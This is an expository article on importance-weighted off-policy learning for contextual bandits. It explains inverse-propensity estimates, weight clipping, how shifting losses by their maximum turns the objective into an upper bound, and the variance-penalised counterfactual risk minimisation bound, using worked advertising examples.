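# Loss sign and loss shifting in importance-weighted learning: lower bounds, upper bounds and policies that avoid the data

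## Estimating a policy's risk from another policy's records

Off-policy learning, in machine learning, trains a new decision rule on the records of an old one, such as those kept by search engines, online shops and hospitals. The records cover only the decisions that the old rule made, and it made some far more often than others. Importance weighting, the usual correction, multiplies each recorded outcome by a ratio that offsets this imbalance. With this method, unlike in ordinary machine learning, adding the same constant to every recorded loss may change which new rule scores best. Scoring failure and success as 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, for instance, adds 1 to every loss. Loss shifting is the choice of that constant, and the sign of the shifted losses determines whether the training objective tends to underestimate or overestimate a new rule's loss.

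### An advertising log

Suppose a web page has a single advertising slot. When a visitor arrives, the advertising system has some information about her and about the page. It picks an advert, partly at random, and she either clicks or doesn't. The system then adds a line to its log recording the information it had, the advert, the probability with which it picked that advert, and whether she clicked. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) uses nearly the same example. Even more careful logging could not show what the visitor would have done with a different advert.

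An engineer who proposes a new rule for picking adverts could try it on live visitors. However, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of adverts on Microsoft's search engine Bing, points out that a live experiment requires a complete implementation of the change, typically takes a couple of months, and competes with other experiments for limited traffic. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bottleneck in large advertising systems, where evaluation on old logs is used to decide which candidates get one of the few live tests. The engineer can therefore start with a counterfactual question: how would the new rule have done if it had picked the adverts while the old rule was filling the log?

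Some terms make the question exact. The information available before the choice is the *context*, x. The advert is the *action*, a. The outcome, expressed as a number for which smaller is better, is the *loss*, δ(x, a). It lies between a known minimum L and a known maximum U, and the log contains it only for the action taken. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each context. The policy that chose the recorded actions is the *logging policy*, π₀, and the new one is the *target policy*, π. The *propensity*, p, is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. Finally, the *risk* of a policy is the loss one should expect from deploying it:

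R(π) = Eₓ [ Σₐ π(a | x) δ(x, a) ]

Eₓ is the average over visitors' contexts, and the sum runs over all actions. In *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) write h and h₀ for the two policies and call them hypotheses. Other authors call π₀ the behaviour policy.

### The weighting identity

The plain average of the recorded losses estimates R(π₀), the risk of the policy already in use. It is a poor estimate of R(π) because, as Swaminathan and Joachims point out, the log over-represents the actions that the logging policy favoured and lacks the losses of actions that were not taken.

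Comparing the average outcome of each action in the log is also unreliable. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover anyway. The same bias arises when an advertising system shows running shoes mainly to runners. It can be corrected if the policy chooses actions at random and the log records the probability of each choice given the context.

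With that probability in hand, the correction takes two lines. Multiply and divide each term of the risk by π₀(a | x):

R(π) = Eₓ [ Σₐ π(a | x) δ(x, a) ]

R(π) = Eₓ [ Σₐ π₀(a | x) · w(x, a) · δ(x, a) ], where w(x, a) = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

The second line is an average over actions that the logging policy chooses, and the log is a sample of exactly those. The ratio w is the *importance weight*. It exceeds 1 for actions that the target policy likes better than the logging policy did, and falls below 1 for actions it likes less. Replacing the expectation by an average over the n lines of the log gives the *inverse-propensity estimate*, or IPS:

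IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

Statisticians call the inverse-propensity estimator the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) still lists inverse-propensity methods among the foundations of practical off-policy evaluation.

A small invented log with two adverts and one context illustrates the arithmetic. A click has loss 0 and a non-click has loss 1. Visitors click on advert A 5% of the time and on advert B 10% of the time.

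| | Advert A | Advert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the logging policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Importance weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Times shown | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 40 | 20 |
| Non-clicks | 760 | 180 |

The plain average loss is 940/1000, or 0.94. The inverse-propensity estimate for the target policy is (760 × 0.25 + 180 × 4)/1000 = 0.91. This estimate matches the policy's true risk, 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90, and doesn't require showing the new mix of adverts to any visitors.

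### When the estimate is right on average

The match was exact because the invented log is perfectly typical. A real log deviates by chance, so a weaker claim holds. IPS is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs π₀ might have produced equals R(π). This follows from the identity, since each term δᵢwᵢ has expectation R(π), so the mean of n such terms does too.

The derivation divides by π₀(a | x), so it fails wherever that probability is zero and the target policy's is not. The logging policy's *support* in a context is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. If the support includes every action, the logging policy has *full support*, and IPS is unbiased for any target policy. For a particular target policy, it is enough that π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0, a weaker condition that Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) call common support in *Cross-Domain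 Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*. A system that always shows the advert with the highest score violates this condition for nearly every alternative policy. A log collected before an advert existed violates it for any policy that might show that advert.

A logging policy usually has to be designed to have full support. In their Bing experiment, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the minimum score an advert needed to appear above the search results by a random factor on each page. The factor fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million result pages in five weeks and used that one log to estimate the effects of a range of higher and lower thresholds.

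IPS also requires recorded propensities, which are often missing. In the systems that Malmir and colleagues describe, auctions, audience targeting and business rules alter the ranking model's choice before an advert is shown, and the resulting probability is not logged. They conclude that IPS cannot be used there, and instead train a model to predict clicks and apply it to the adverts each candidate policy would have shown.

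Full support has a second consequence, which matters a good deal for the effects of shifting a loss. The expected weight is 1, whatever the target policy:

Eₓ [ Σₐ π₀(a | x) · π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ] = Eₓ [ Σₐ π(a | x) ] = 1

The *mean weight* S, the average of the wᵢ over an actual log, should therefore lie near 1. In the table it is exactly 1, since (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4)/1000 = 1. If the logging policy had by chance shown advert B 220 times and A 780 times, with the same click rates, S would be 1.075 and the estimated risk would be 0.977, while the true risk would still be 0.91. The estimate would change only because of the logging policy's random choice of adverts.

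### Huge weights, and clipping

IPS estimates are correct on average, but individual estimates can vary widely when propensities are small. If a target policy always shows an advert that the logging policy showed once in a thousand times, each record of that advert has a weight of 1,000. In a log of 1,000 lines, the advert has a 37% chance of never appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more often, which makes the mean weight 0, 1 or at least 2 respectively. The average over all possible logs is still correct, but any one log is almost useless. Because the expected weight is 1, the expected squared weight can reach but not exceed the largest weight, so the variance of IPS can grow in proportion to the most extreme weight. Extreme weights are almost unavoidable when there are many actions. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action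 Spaces*, works with up to a million actions, and with a million the average propensity in any context is one in a million.

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released records of more than 103 million banners from the advertising company Criteo, each with one to six product slots. The logging policy had full support and filled the slots one after another by weighted random draws, so a banner's propensity is the product of the probabilities of its draws. The inverse propensity averaged about 12 for one-slot banners. For six-slot banners it averaged 3.5 billion, with a largest value above two quadrillion, in a slice of 14 million recorded banners.

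Lefortier and colleagues then computed the mean weight for a policy that picks products uniformly at random. It was 0.98 with one slot, but 0.51 with six slots and 0.37 with five, and the 99% confidence intervals for those two, based on a normal approximation, were far from 1. The propensities need not be wrong for this to happen. Much of the expected weight comes from banners so improbable that they never appeared in the log, and the spread of the logged weights does not show that they are missing. Lefortier and colleagues restricted their benchmark to the one-slot case.

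The common remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a cap M by M:

clipped IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ min{M, wᵢ}

No line of the log can now contribute more than M times the largest absolute loss, which bounds the variance, but the cap also biases the estimate. With a cap of 2 in the table above, advert B's weight drops from 4 to 2 and the estimate from 0.91 to 0.55. Lowering M makes the estimate more stable but more biased, so M has to be tuned.

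"Clipping" also refers to some related methods. Bottou and colleagues set weights above the threshold to zero, and found that the fifth-largest ratio in the data worked well as the threshold. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum for the propensity, so that the denominator cannot become too small. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights at M, and *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name "clipping" for this version.

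### Rewards and losses

About half of this literature uses rewards, for which larger is better. Natsubori and colleagues, for example, estimate a policy's *value*, its expected reward, and look for the policy that maximises it. Aouali and colleagues and Sakhi and colleagues define the loss as minus the reward, so the risk is minus the value. A reward in [0, 1] becomes a loss in [−1, 0], with a click counted as −1 and a non-click as 0. Negating an upper bound on the risk therefore gives a lower bound on the value.

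The loss can also be defined as 1 minus the reward, as in the table. This loss looks more natural because it lies in [0, 1] and is never negative. The target policy in the table has a value of 0.09, so its risk is −0.09 if the loss is the negative of the reward and 0.91 if the loss is 1 minus the reward. The two risks differ by 1 for every policy, so they rank all policies in the same order, and either definition serves equally well for comparing true risks.

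The choice of zero point for the loss is arbitrary in supervised learning too, where the training data include the correct answer for every example. Given a set of labelled images, one can compute any classifier's loss on every image, whichever labels it predicts. Adding a constant c to the loss function therefore raises every classifier's average loss by exactly c and doesn't change which classifier has the lowest average, so practitioners rarely think about it.

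The inverse-propensity estimate does not have this invariance. Two simple policies illustrate this on the earlier log, in which advert A appeared 780 times and got 39 clicks, and advert B appeared 220 times and got 22 clicks. One policy always shows A, which gives each appearance of A a weight of 1.25, and the other always shows B, which gives each appearance of B a weight of 5.

| Loss for a click / a non-click | IPS, always A | IPS, always B | Lower estimate |
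|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.926 | 0.990 | A |
| −1 / 0 | −0.049 | −0.110 | B |

Both rows use the same log and the same click rates, one in ten for B and one in twenty for A. A learner that minimises the estimate chooses A, the worse advert, when the losses are 0 and 1, but chooses B when 1 is subtracted from every loss. Joachims and colleagues warn more generally that, on finite samples, adding a constant to every loss can dramatically change which policy minimises the estimate.

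## The 2015 argument: nonnegative losses give a lower bound, shifted losses an upper bound

Joachims had offered an explanation for this sensitivity three years earlier. The conference paper *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) explained it in a few lines under the heading "Optimal Loss Scaling", which Swaminathan and Joachims revised for the longer journal article that followed in September. In their account, the reweighted objective falls below a policy's true risk when all losses are zero or positive, and above it when all losses are zero or negative. Training selects the policy with the smallest objective, so an objective that is too low can lead to a bad choice. They therefore subtract the largest possible loss from every recorded loss before training, so that none is positive.

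In an example with a single context, actions a, b and c have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from a minimum L of 0 to a maximum U of 1. The logging policy chooses a and b half the time each and never chooses c. The best policy always chooses a and the worst always chooses c, but the log has no record of c and so no evidence that c is bad.

### What the reweighted objective leaves out

The argument concerns the average value of the clipped estimate over all the logs that π₀ might have produced:

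Rᴹ(π) = E₀[ δ · min{M, w} ]

E₀ is the average over contexts and over actions drawn from the logging policy. As the log grows, the clipped estimate converges to Rᴹ(π), so more data from the same logging policy cannot remove a difference between Rᴹ(π) and the risk R(π).

To find the gap, split the risk according to whether the logging policy could have chosen the action:

R(π) = E₀[ δ w ] + Eₓ[ Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a), over actions with π₀(a | x) = 0 ]

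The weighting identity holds for the supported actions and gives the first term. The second term is the loss from actions outside the support. Each weight also splits into the part below the cap and the excess above it, w = min{M, w} + (w − M)₊, where (w − M)₊ is zero if the weight doesn't reach the cap. Substituting this into the first term gives

R(π) − Rᴹ(π) = E₀[ δ (w − M)₊ ] + Eₓ[ Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a), over actions with π₀(a | x) = 0 ]

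This equation holds for losses of any sign. If δ ≥ 0, neither term on the right can be negative, so Rᴹ(π) ≤ R(π) and the expected objective is a lower bound on the risk.

The objective omits the sum over unsupported actions because inverse-propensity weighting in effect gives them a loss of zero. *Taming the Monster* (2014) describes the weighting as filling in a made-up reward for every action in every record. The action taken gets its reward divided by its propensity, and all the others get zero. The same applies to losses. In the example, action a gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in half of the records and 0 in the other half, which averages to its true loss of 0.2. Action c gets 0 in every record, so the policy that always chooses c has an expected objective of 0, although its risk is 0.9.

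In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove that this sum is exactly the bias of the unclipped estimate. They also give an example in which, written as losses, a good policy has a risk of 0.1 and a bad policy has a risk of 0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions, each with a loss of 1, the objective omits 0.6 of its risk. That leaves 0.1, the same as the good policy's risk, so a learner may return the bad policy even with unlimited data.

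Clipping removes the other term, E₀[δ(w − M)₊]. The policy that always chooses a gives that action a weight of 2. With a cap of 1.5, its expected objective is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, which is 0.05 below its risk. For always choosing b, the expected objective is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The policy that chooses a still ranks ahead of the one that chooses b, but a cap can do much more harm when propensities are small. Suppose the logging policy did choose c one time in a hundred, and otherwise chose a and b equally often. Always choosing c would then give c a weight of 100. With a cap of 10, the expected objective would be 0.01 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for always choosing c, while always choosing a would keep its correct value of 0.2. A learner would pick c, the worst of the three actions, even though the logging policy has full support.

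### Why a minimiser needs an upper bound

The estimate is too low by an amount that depends on the policy, and the error is largest for policies that put probability where the log has little or no data. This does more harm than an error of the same size for every policy would. In the original example, moving one percentage point of probability from a to c lowers the expected objective by 0.002 and raises the true risk by 0.007. A learner that minimizes the objective therefore keeps moving probability from a to c until all the probability is on c.

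The difference between the two kinds of bound shows up in a comparison with some other policy π′ that the learner could have chosen. Let π̂ be the policy with the smallest objective. If the objective is a lower bound, then Rᴹ(π̂) ≤ Rᴹ(π′) ≤ R(π′). This chain limits the objective of π̂ but puts no limit on its risk. With an objective B that is an upper bound, the chain is

R(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) ≤ B(π′)

and the risk of the chosen policy is at most the smallest bound available. The bound can still be loose for many policies. Looseness may cause the learner to pass over a good policy, but it can't make a bad policy look better than it is.

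Penalising uncertain estimates does not help either, because it does not rule out policies far from the log. Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty to their training objective that grows with the variance of the weighted losses. If a policy gives zero probability to every recorded action, each term δᵢwᵢ is zero, so the estimate and the sample variance are both 0. Since 0 is the lowest estimate that nonnegative losses allow, the policy gets the best possible score and incurs no penalty, even though the log contains no information about it.

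### Subtracting the largest loss

Subtracting U from every loss makes all the losses zero or negative, and the two missing terms change sign with them. The true risk falls by exactly U, because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. Applying the decomposition to δ − U and then adding U back gives

R(π) ≤ U + E₀[ (δ − U) · min{M, w} ]

The right-hand side exceeds the risk by

E₀[ (U − δ)(w − M)₊ ] + Eₓ[ Σ π(a | x)(U − δ(x, a)), over actions with π₀(a | x) = 0 ]

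Both terms are nonnegative for every policy. For the policy that always chooses c, the first term is zero and the second is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the bound is 1. For the policy that always chooses a, with a cap of 1.5, the second term is zero and the first is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the bound is 0.4.

The table gives the expected objectives of several policies. The shifted columns have U added back so that every value is on the scale of the original losses.

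| Policy | True risk | Original losses, no cap | Original losses, M = 1.5 | Shifted losses, no cap | Shifted losses, M = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Always c | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logging policy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| a 75%, b 25% | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

With the original losses, c has the lowest value with or without the cap. With the shifted losses and no cap, a has the lowest. With the shifted losses and the cap of 1.5, always choosing a scores worse than the logging policy, and the mixture in the last row, whose weight on a is exactly 1.5, scores best. A learner that minimises the capped bound would choose this mixture and give up an improvement of 0.075 in true risk, but it would still do better than the logging policy. The logging policy's weights all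 equal 1, so for any cap of at least 1 its bound equals its risk. If the logging policy is among the candidates, the minimiser of the expected shifted objective therefore cannot have a higher risk than the logging policy.

Expanding the right-hand side of the inequality makes the role of the constant easier to see:

U + E₀[ (δ − U) · min{M, w} ] = E₀[ δ · min{M, w} ] + U · (1 − E₀[ min{M, w} ])

The last bracket is the share of the target policy's probability that the capped log does not account for. With a cap of 1.5, it is 0.25 for always choosing a and 1 for always choosing c. The shifted objective assigns the maximum loss to this missing share, so for a it is 0.15 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. Subtracting some other constant C would assign the share a loss of C, and leaving the losses unshifted assigns it zero. In the journal article, Swaminathan and Joachims likewise say the transformation assumes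 that a new policy will, in the worst case, incur the maximum loss if it picks an action not seen in the log, and they call this assumption very conservative.

Avoiding the wrong choice can require a much smaller shift than guaranteeing a bound does. In the example, subtracting any constant above 0.2 puts a ahead of c. But with a constant of 0.3, the estimated risk of always choosing c would be 0.3, well below its true risk of 0.9. The size of a sufficient constant also depends on unknown losses, whereas subtracting U works for any losses in the range.

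### Rewards, and an earlier interval

Earlier work on learning from logs needed such a correction less because it mostly maximised rewards. When rewards can't be negative, zero is the worst value to fill in for an action missing from the log. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, learned to place adverts from a month of an advertising company's records, counting a click as a reward of 1. They estimated the propensities from how often each advert had appeared on each page, and set a minimum value, or floor, for them. For a policy that always picks the same advert on a given page, a floor of 0.05 is equivalent to capping the weight at 20. They prove that with correct propensities the expected estimate never exceeds the policy's true value, though it may fall far below. They call this an "underestimate, but don't overestimate" property, and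 point out that it makes it safe to let an optimiser search freely.

The results of Strehl and colleagues show this underestimation. The estimated click rate of a policy that chose at random among the adverts that had appeared on a page fell from 0.0154 to 0.0111 when the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Another policy chose whichever of about 880,000 adverts had the highest predicted click rate, whether or not it had ever appeared on the page. On a smaller test set, its estimate was 0, the lowest of all the policies. Strehl and colleagues checked whether it had found good adverts that the company had not tried, and reported that its choices were implausible. If they had instead given each non-click a loss of 1 and minimised the estimated loss, a policy that never chose the logged advert would also have scored 0, but that would have been the best possible score.

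With the worst-case shift, minimising δ − U is the same as maximising U − δ, a reward that is never negative. A lower bound on the expected reward gives an upper bound on the risk, which is the safe kind of bound to minimise. Swaminathan and Joachims mention in the journal article that the earlier approaches framed the problem as maximising rewards.

The upper bound also has a precedent in an interval that Bottou and colleagues derived for the average, under the new policy, of a quantity between 0 and a known maximum. The lower end is the clipped expectation. The upper end adds to this the maximum multiplied by one minus the mean clipped weight, which is the expanded formula above with a different clipping rule. Their rule sets large weights to zero, which makes the upper end looser for the same threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the policy that always chooses a would have an upper end of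 1, compared with 0.4 under the cap.

Bottou and colleagues used the interval for evaluation, so they needed both ends. Its width depends on the part of the new policy that the log covers poorly, and a larger log of the same kind does not reduce it. They recommended changing how the data are collected when this width is the main source of uncertainty, and collecting more data in the same way when sampling error is. In their Bing experiment, the interval widened sharply once the proposed advert thresholds left the range covered by the randomisation. Within that range, predictions for thresholds about 18% lower closely matched the results measured on separate live traffic.

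### Shift and scale

The transformation that Swaminathan and Joachims recommend also divides by the width of the loss range:

δ′ = (δ − U) / (U − L)

The new losses lie between −1 and 0. Only the subtraction affects which policy minimises the objective. Dividing every loss by the same positive number divides every policy's objective by that number, so the policies stay in the same order. This remains true if the objective includes a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the weighted losses, because the standard deviation is divided by the same number.

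Rescaling the losses does matter when the objective includes a penalty that does not depend on them. In the journal article, the general form of the objective includes an additional term for the complexity of the policy, and the training algorithm penalises large parameters directly. Suppose a more complicated policy lowers the average loss by 0.1 and adds 0.05 to such a penalty, so the learner chooses it. If all losses were ten times smaller, the policy would lower the average loss by only 0.01 but still add 0.05 to the penalty, and the learner would keep the simpler policy. Rescaling the losses therefore has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty, so anyone who rescales them should retune the penalty. The proof of the finite-sample guarantee also relies on the fixed range, with losses between −1 and 0.

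Subtracting U protects against missing data but can make the estimate noisier. For always choosing a without a cap, each record contributes 0.4 or 0 with equal probability under the original losses, so the standard deviation is 0.2. Under the shifted losses, each record contributes −1.6 or 0, and the standard deviation is 0.8. In a log of 1,000 records, the standard error rises from about 0.006 to about 0.025. The increase is largest for policies that choose low-loss actions, which are the policies a learner most wants to find, because subtracting U moves their losses furthest from zero.

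### How tight the bound is

The conference paper claims without proof that its upper bound is the tightest possible without additional assumptions. This is correct for the inequality printed there, which has no cap on the weights. A log generated by the example's logging policy would look the same whether the loss of c were 0, 0.9 or 1. An upper bound computed from only the log and the loss range must hold in all three cases, so the bound for the policy that always chooses c can't be less than 1. For a policy that mixes supported and unsupported actions, a long enough log determines the supported part exactly, and the same reasoning applies to the unsupported part.

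Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) give the general result in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They divide a policy's value into a part the data identify and a part from actions the logging policy never takes. If the only assumption is that outcomes lie in a known interval, the tightest upper bound sets the missing outcomes to the top of the interval, and the tightest lower bound sets them to the bottom. With losses instead of rewards, their upper bound matches the unclipped 2015 inequality term for term. They identify this result as a version of the bounds Manski introduced in 1990 for causal questions with missing outcomes. Narrower bounds require further assumptions, for example that similar contexts have similar outcomes.

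The claim no longer holds when the weights are clipped. The losses of supported actions can be learned from the data, so assigning the loss U to part of their weight is a choice made to control variance, and a smaller bound would be justified with a long log. In the example, the cap raises the bound for the policy that always chooses action a from 0.2, its exact risk, to 0.4.

Even the tightest bound may be too loose to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. For the average effect of a treatment, the bounds are as wide as the whole range of the outcome and often include zero. Loose bounds are less of a problem for learning than for evaluation, since a learner only needs to find a policy whose bound is low and can ignore policies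 whose bounds are uninformative. But it can miss real improvements by ignoring them. Subtracting U stops c from looking good merely because it lacks data, but doesn't reveal its true loss. If c had a loss of 0 instead of 0.9, a learner using the shifted objective would still choose a, with a loss of 0.2. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the shortfall from missing support is at least the width of the reward range times the largest probability that any candidate policy gives to unsupported actions.

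The bound also depends on knowing U. With clicks this is easy, because a non-click is the worst outcome. With a loss such as the cost of a hospital stay, someone has to choose U. If U is too low, the inequality can fail. With U set to 0.6, the computed bound for always choosing c would be 0.6, but the true risk would be 0.9. If U is too high, the inequality still holds, but every missing share of probability adds more to the bound. With U set to 10 and a cap of 1.5, the bound for always choosing a rises to 0.15 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.65, while the logging policy's bound stays at 0.35, so the learner more strongly favors policies whose weights stay within the cap. If the loss has no maximum, a worst-case shift is impossible.

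### From "because" to "partially because"

In the conference paper, Swaminathan and Joachims state the inequality with unclipped weights, although the training objective next to it has clipped ones. This is a gap in the presentation more than an error, since capping the weights of nonpositive losses can only raise the right-hand side, and the last step of their proof of the error bound already relies on that fact. In the journal version, they correctly put the cap into the inequality and drop the claim that the bound is the tightest possible, which is false once the weights are capped. They also require the cap M to be at least 1, where before they required only that it be positive. With a cap below 1, even the logging policy's weights would be clipped and its bound would no longer be exact.

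The most important change is a single word. The conference paper attributes the degenerate result, in which a policy that avoids the log gets a perfect score, to the fact that nonnegative losses make the objective a lower bound. The journal version says that it arises "partially" for this reason. The qualification is necessary because, when the target policy stays within the support and no weight exceeds the cap, both missing terms are zero and

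E₀[ δ w ] = R(π) = U + E₀[ (δ − U) w ]

The two inequalities are now equalities, so on average the original objective no longer understates the risk and the shifted one no longer overstates it. The distinction between lower and upper bounds therefore can't explain any difference between the two objectives.

The advertising log with 780 appearances of advert A and 220 of advert B is such a case. The logging policy had full support and nothing was clipped, yet the shift changed which advert won. The policy that always shows B has a true risk of 0.90. Its estimated risk was 0.990 with nonnegative losses and 0.89 with shifted losses, after adding 1 back. The first estimate is above the true risk and the second is below it, the reverse of what the 2015 inequalities might suggest. B had appeared more often than its propensity implied, so the mean weight for this policy was 1.1 instead of 1. The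 shifted formula therefore subtracted a tenth of U, whereas it would normally add something for missing weight.

The upper bound therefore holds on average but can fail on a single log, so a guarantee for one log needs an extra margin for chance. Even with full support, a flexible policy can avoid the particular actions that a finite log contains. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, also from 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims trace this avoidance to the mean weight. They also find that negative losses cause a different failure, in which the learner favours policies that over-represent the log.

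## A learning rule from the shifted loss: the variance-penalised bound and POEM

That margin has to be large enough for every policy the learner might choose. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that, by the central limit theorem, the estimate from a large log falls below its expected value about half the time, even for a single policy fixed in advance. So even without clipping or missing actions, about half of such logs make the policy look better than it is.

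Choosing among many policies makes this worse, because the lowest estimate tends to be too low by chance. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and their estimates are unbiased, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.01. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.03 too low. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore add a margin to each policy's estimate and choose the policy with the lowest total, a principle they call *counterfactual risk minimisation*.

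### The bound

Assume that the losses have already been shifted and scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Let uᵢ = δᵢ min{M, wᵢ} be the contribution of record i, so that the clipped estimate is the average of the uᵢ, and let Var be their sample variance. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, for a log of at least 16 records, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ for all policies in the class at once:

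R(π) ≤ clipped IPS(π) + √(18 · Var · Q / n) + 15 · M · Q / (n − 1), where Q = log(10N / γ)

The bound has to hold for all policies at once because the learner sees the log before it chooses a policy. N is a *covering number*, which measures how flexible the class is. A class can contain infinitely many policies, but many of them treat a given set of records almost identically. A few policies can therefore represent the rest, if each policy in the class has a representative whose scaled contributions uᵢ/M differ from its own by at most 1/n on every record. N is the smallest number of representatives that is enough for any set of 2n records.

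The proof converts the problem into one that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, had already solved. They bound the averages of functions whose values lie between 0 and 1, so Swaminathan and Joachims define

f(x, a) = 1 + δ(x, a) · min{M, w(x, a)} / M

The clipped weight divided by M lies between 0 and 1, and the loss lies between −1 and 0, so f lies between 0 and 1. The proof first uses the loss range here.

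Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can fall below the true average and gives a narrower margin when the variance is small. The true variance is unknown, so they replace it with the sample variance and widen the margin slightly. To cover an infinite class, they imagine a second log of the same length and compare the two logs' averages. Only the values of f on the 2n records now matter, so a finite set of representatives can stand in for the whole class. They randomly swap records between the two logs, bound the chance of a large difference for each representative, and add up these chances. The result is

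E₀[f] ≤ average of f + √(18 · Var(f) · Q / n) + 15 · Q / (n − 1)

To return to losses, note that E₀[f] = 1 + Rᴹ(π)/M, that the average of f is 1 plus the clipped estimate divided by M, and that Var(f) = Var/M². Multiplying through by M and cancelling the M on each side gives the theorem's right-hand side as a bound on Rᴹ(π). (Swaminathan and Joachims made two slips in these conversions in the conference paper, but the theorem there is the same.)

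The last step again uses the loss range, δ ≤ 0, and doesn't need full support. Because the loss is never positive, the risk R(π) is at most Rᴹ(π), so an upper bound on Rᴹ(π) is also an upper bound on the risk.

With losses between 0 and 1, every step except the last would still work. Defining f as δ · min{M, w}/M, which also lies between 0 and 1, would give a valid bound on Rᴹ(π), but not on the risk. In the earlier example, the bound for the policy that always chooses c would shrink towards 0 as the log grew, while the risk stayed at 0.9.

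To express the theorem in the original units, multiply the whole right-hand side by U − L and add U:

R(π) ≤ U + (U − L) · [ clipped IPS of the rescaled losses + √(18 · Var · Q / n) + 15 · M · Q / (n − 1) ]

Var is still the variance computed from the rescaled losses. If the loss counts errors from 0 to 6, a margin of 0.065 on the rescaled losses corresponds to a margin of 0.39 errors.

### How large the margin is

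If N = 1,000, γ = 0.05, M = 10 and Var = 1, then Q = log(200,000), or about 12.2. With 100,000 records, the variance term is 0.047 and the last term is 0.018, for a total of 0.065. With 1,000 records, they are 0.47 and 1.83, for a total of 2.30. The rescaled risk is always between −1 and 0, so a margin of 2.30 makes the bound vacuous for any realistic estimate. Even if a policy's estimated risk is −1, the lowest possible true risk, the bound drops below 0 only after about 2,600 records.

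Much of this margin comes from covering an infinite class of policies. Maurer and Pontil also give a bound for a finite list of policies and compare it with Hoeffding's inequality, an older result that ignores the variance. The table applies all three bounds to the same numbers.

| Total margin on the rescaled risk | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, list of 1,000 policies | 0.70 | 0.070 |
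| Variance-based, list of 1,000 policies | 0.39 | 0.017 |
| Swaminathan and Joachims, N = 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.065 |

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every policy, so adding it would not change which policy has the lowest total. The variance-based margins differ between policies, so adding them can change which policy is chosen.

### The variance penalty

The last term of the theorem is the same for every policy in the class, so a learner can drop it. The training objective that remains is

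clipped IPS(π) + λ · √(Var / n)

Under the theorem, λ would be √(18Q), which is 14.8 in the example. Swaminathan and Joachims tune λ instead. With λ = 0, the objective is the plain clipped estimate.

A variance penalty can help even though a noisy estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Maurer and Pontil explain why with a choice between two options, one whose loss is always exactly 1/2 and one whose loss is 0 or 1 with an average slightly above 1/2. A learner that compares only averages will sometimes choose the noisy option because of a lucky sample, and its expected shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/√n. With a suitable variance penalty, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n. In a simulation with 500 options, the penalty gave a consistent but small advantage relative to the risk of the best option.

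They also expect the penalty to do harm when the better options have higher variance. They call this situation somewhat unnatural, but it is common in learning from logs. A policy that concentrates on one good action has large weights on the records of that action and zero weight on all others, and subtracting U makes the contributions of low-loss actions even larger. The penalty then favours policies close to the logging policy over better ones farther away.

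Faury and colleagues give another interpretation of the penalty, in which an adversary reweights the records in the log. The chi-square divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, limits how far the adversary can change the weights. They prove that, if this limit is small enough, the worst average loss the adversary can produce equals the clipped estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Because the adversary can only reweight existing records, the penalty does not account for actions missing from the log.

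### How avoidance comes back

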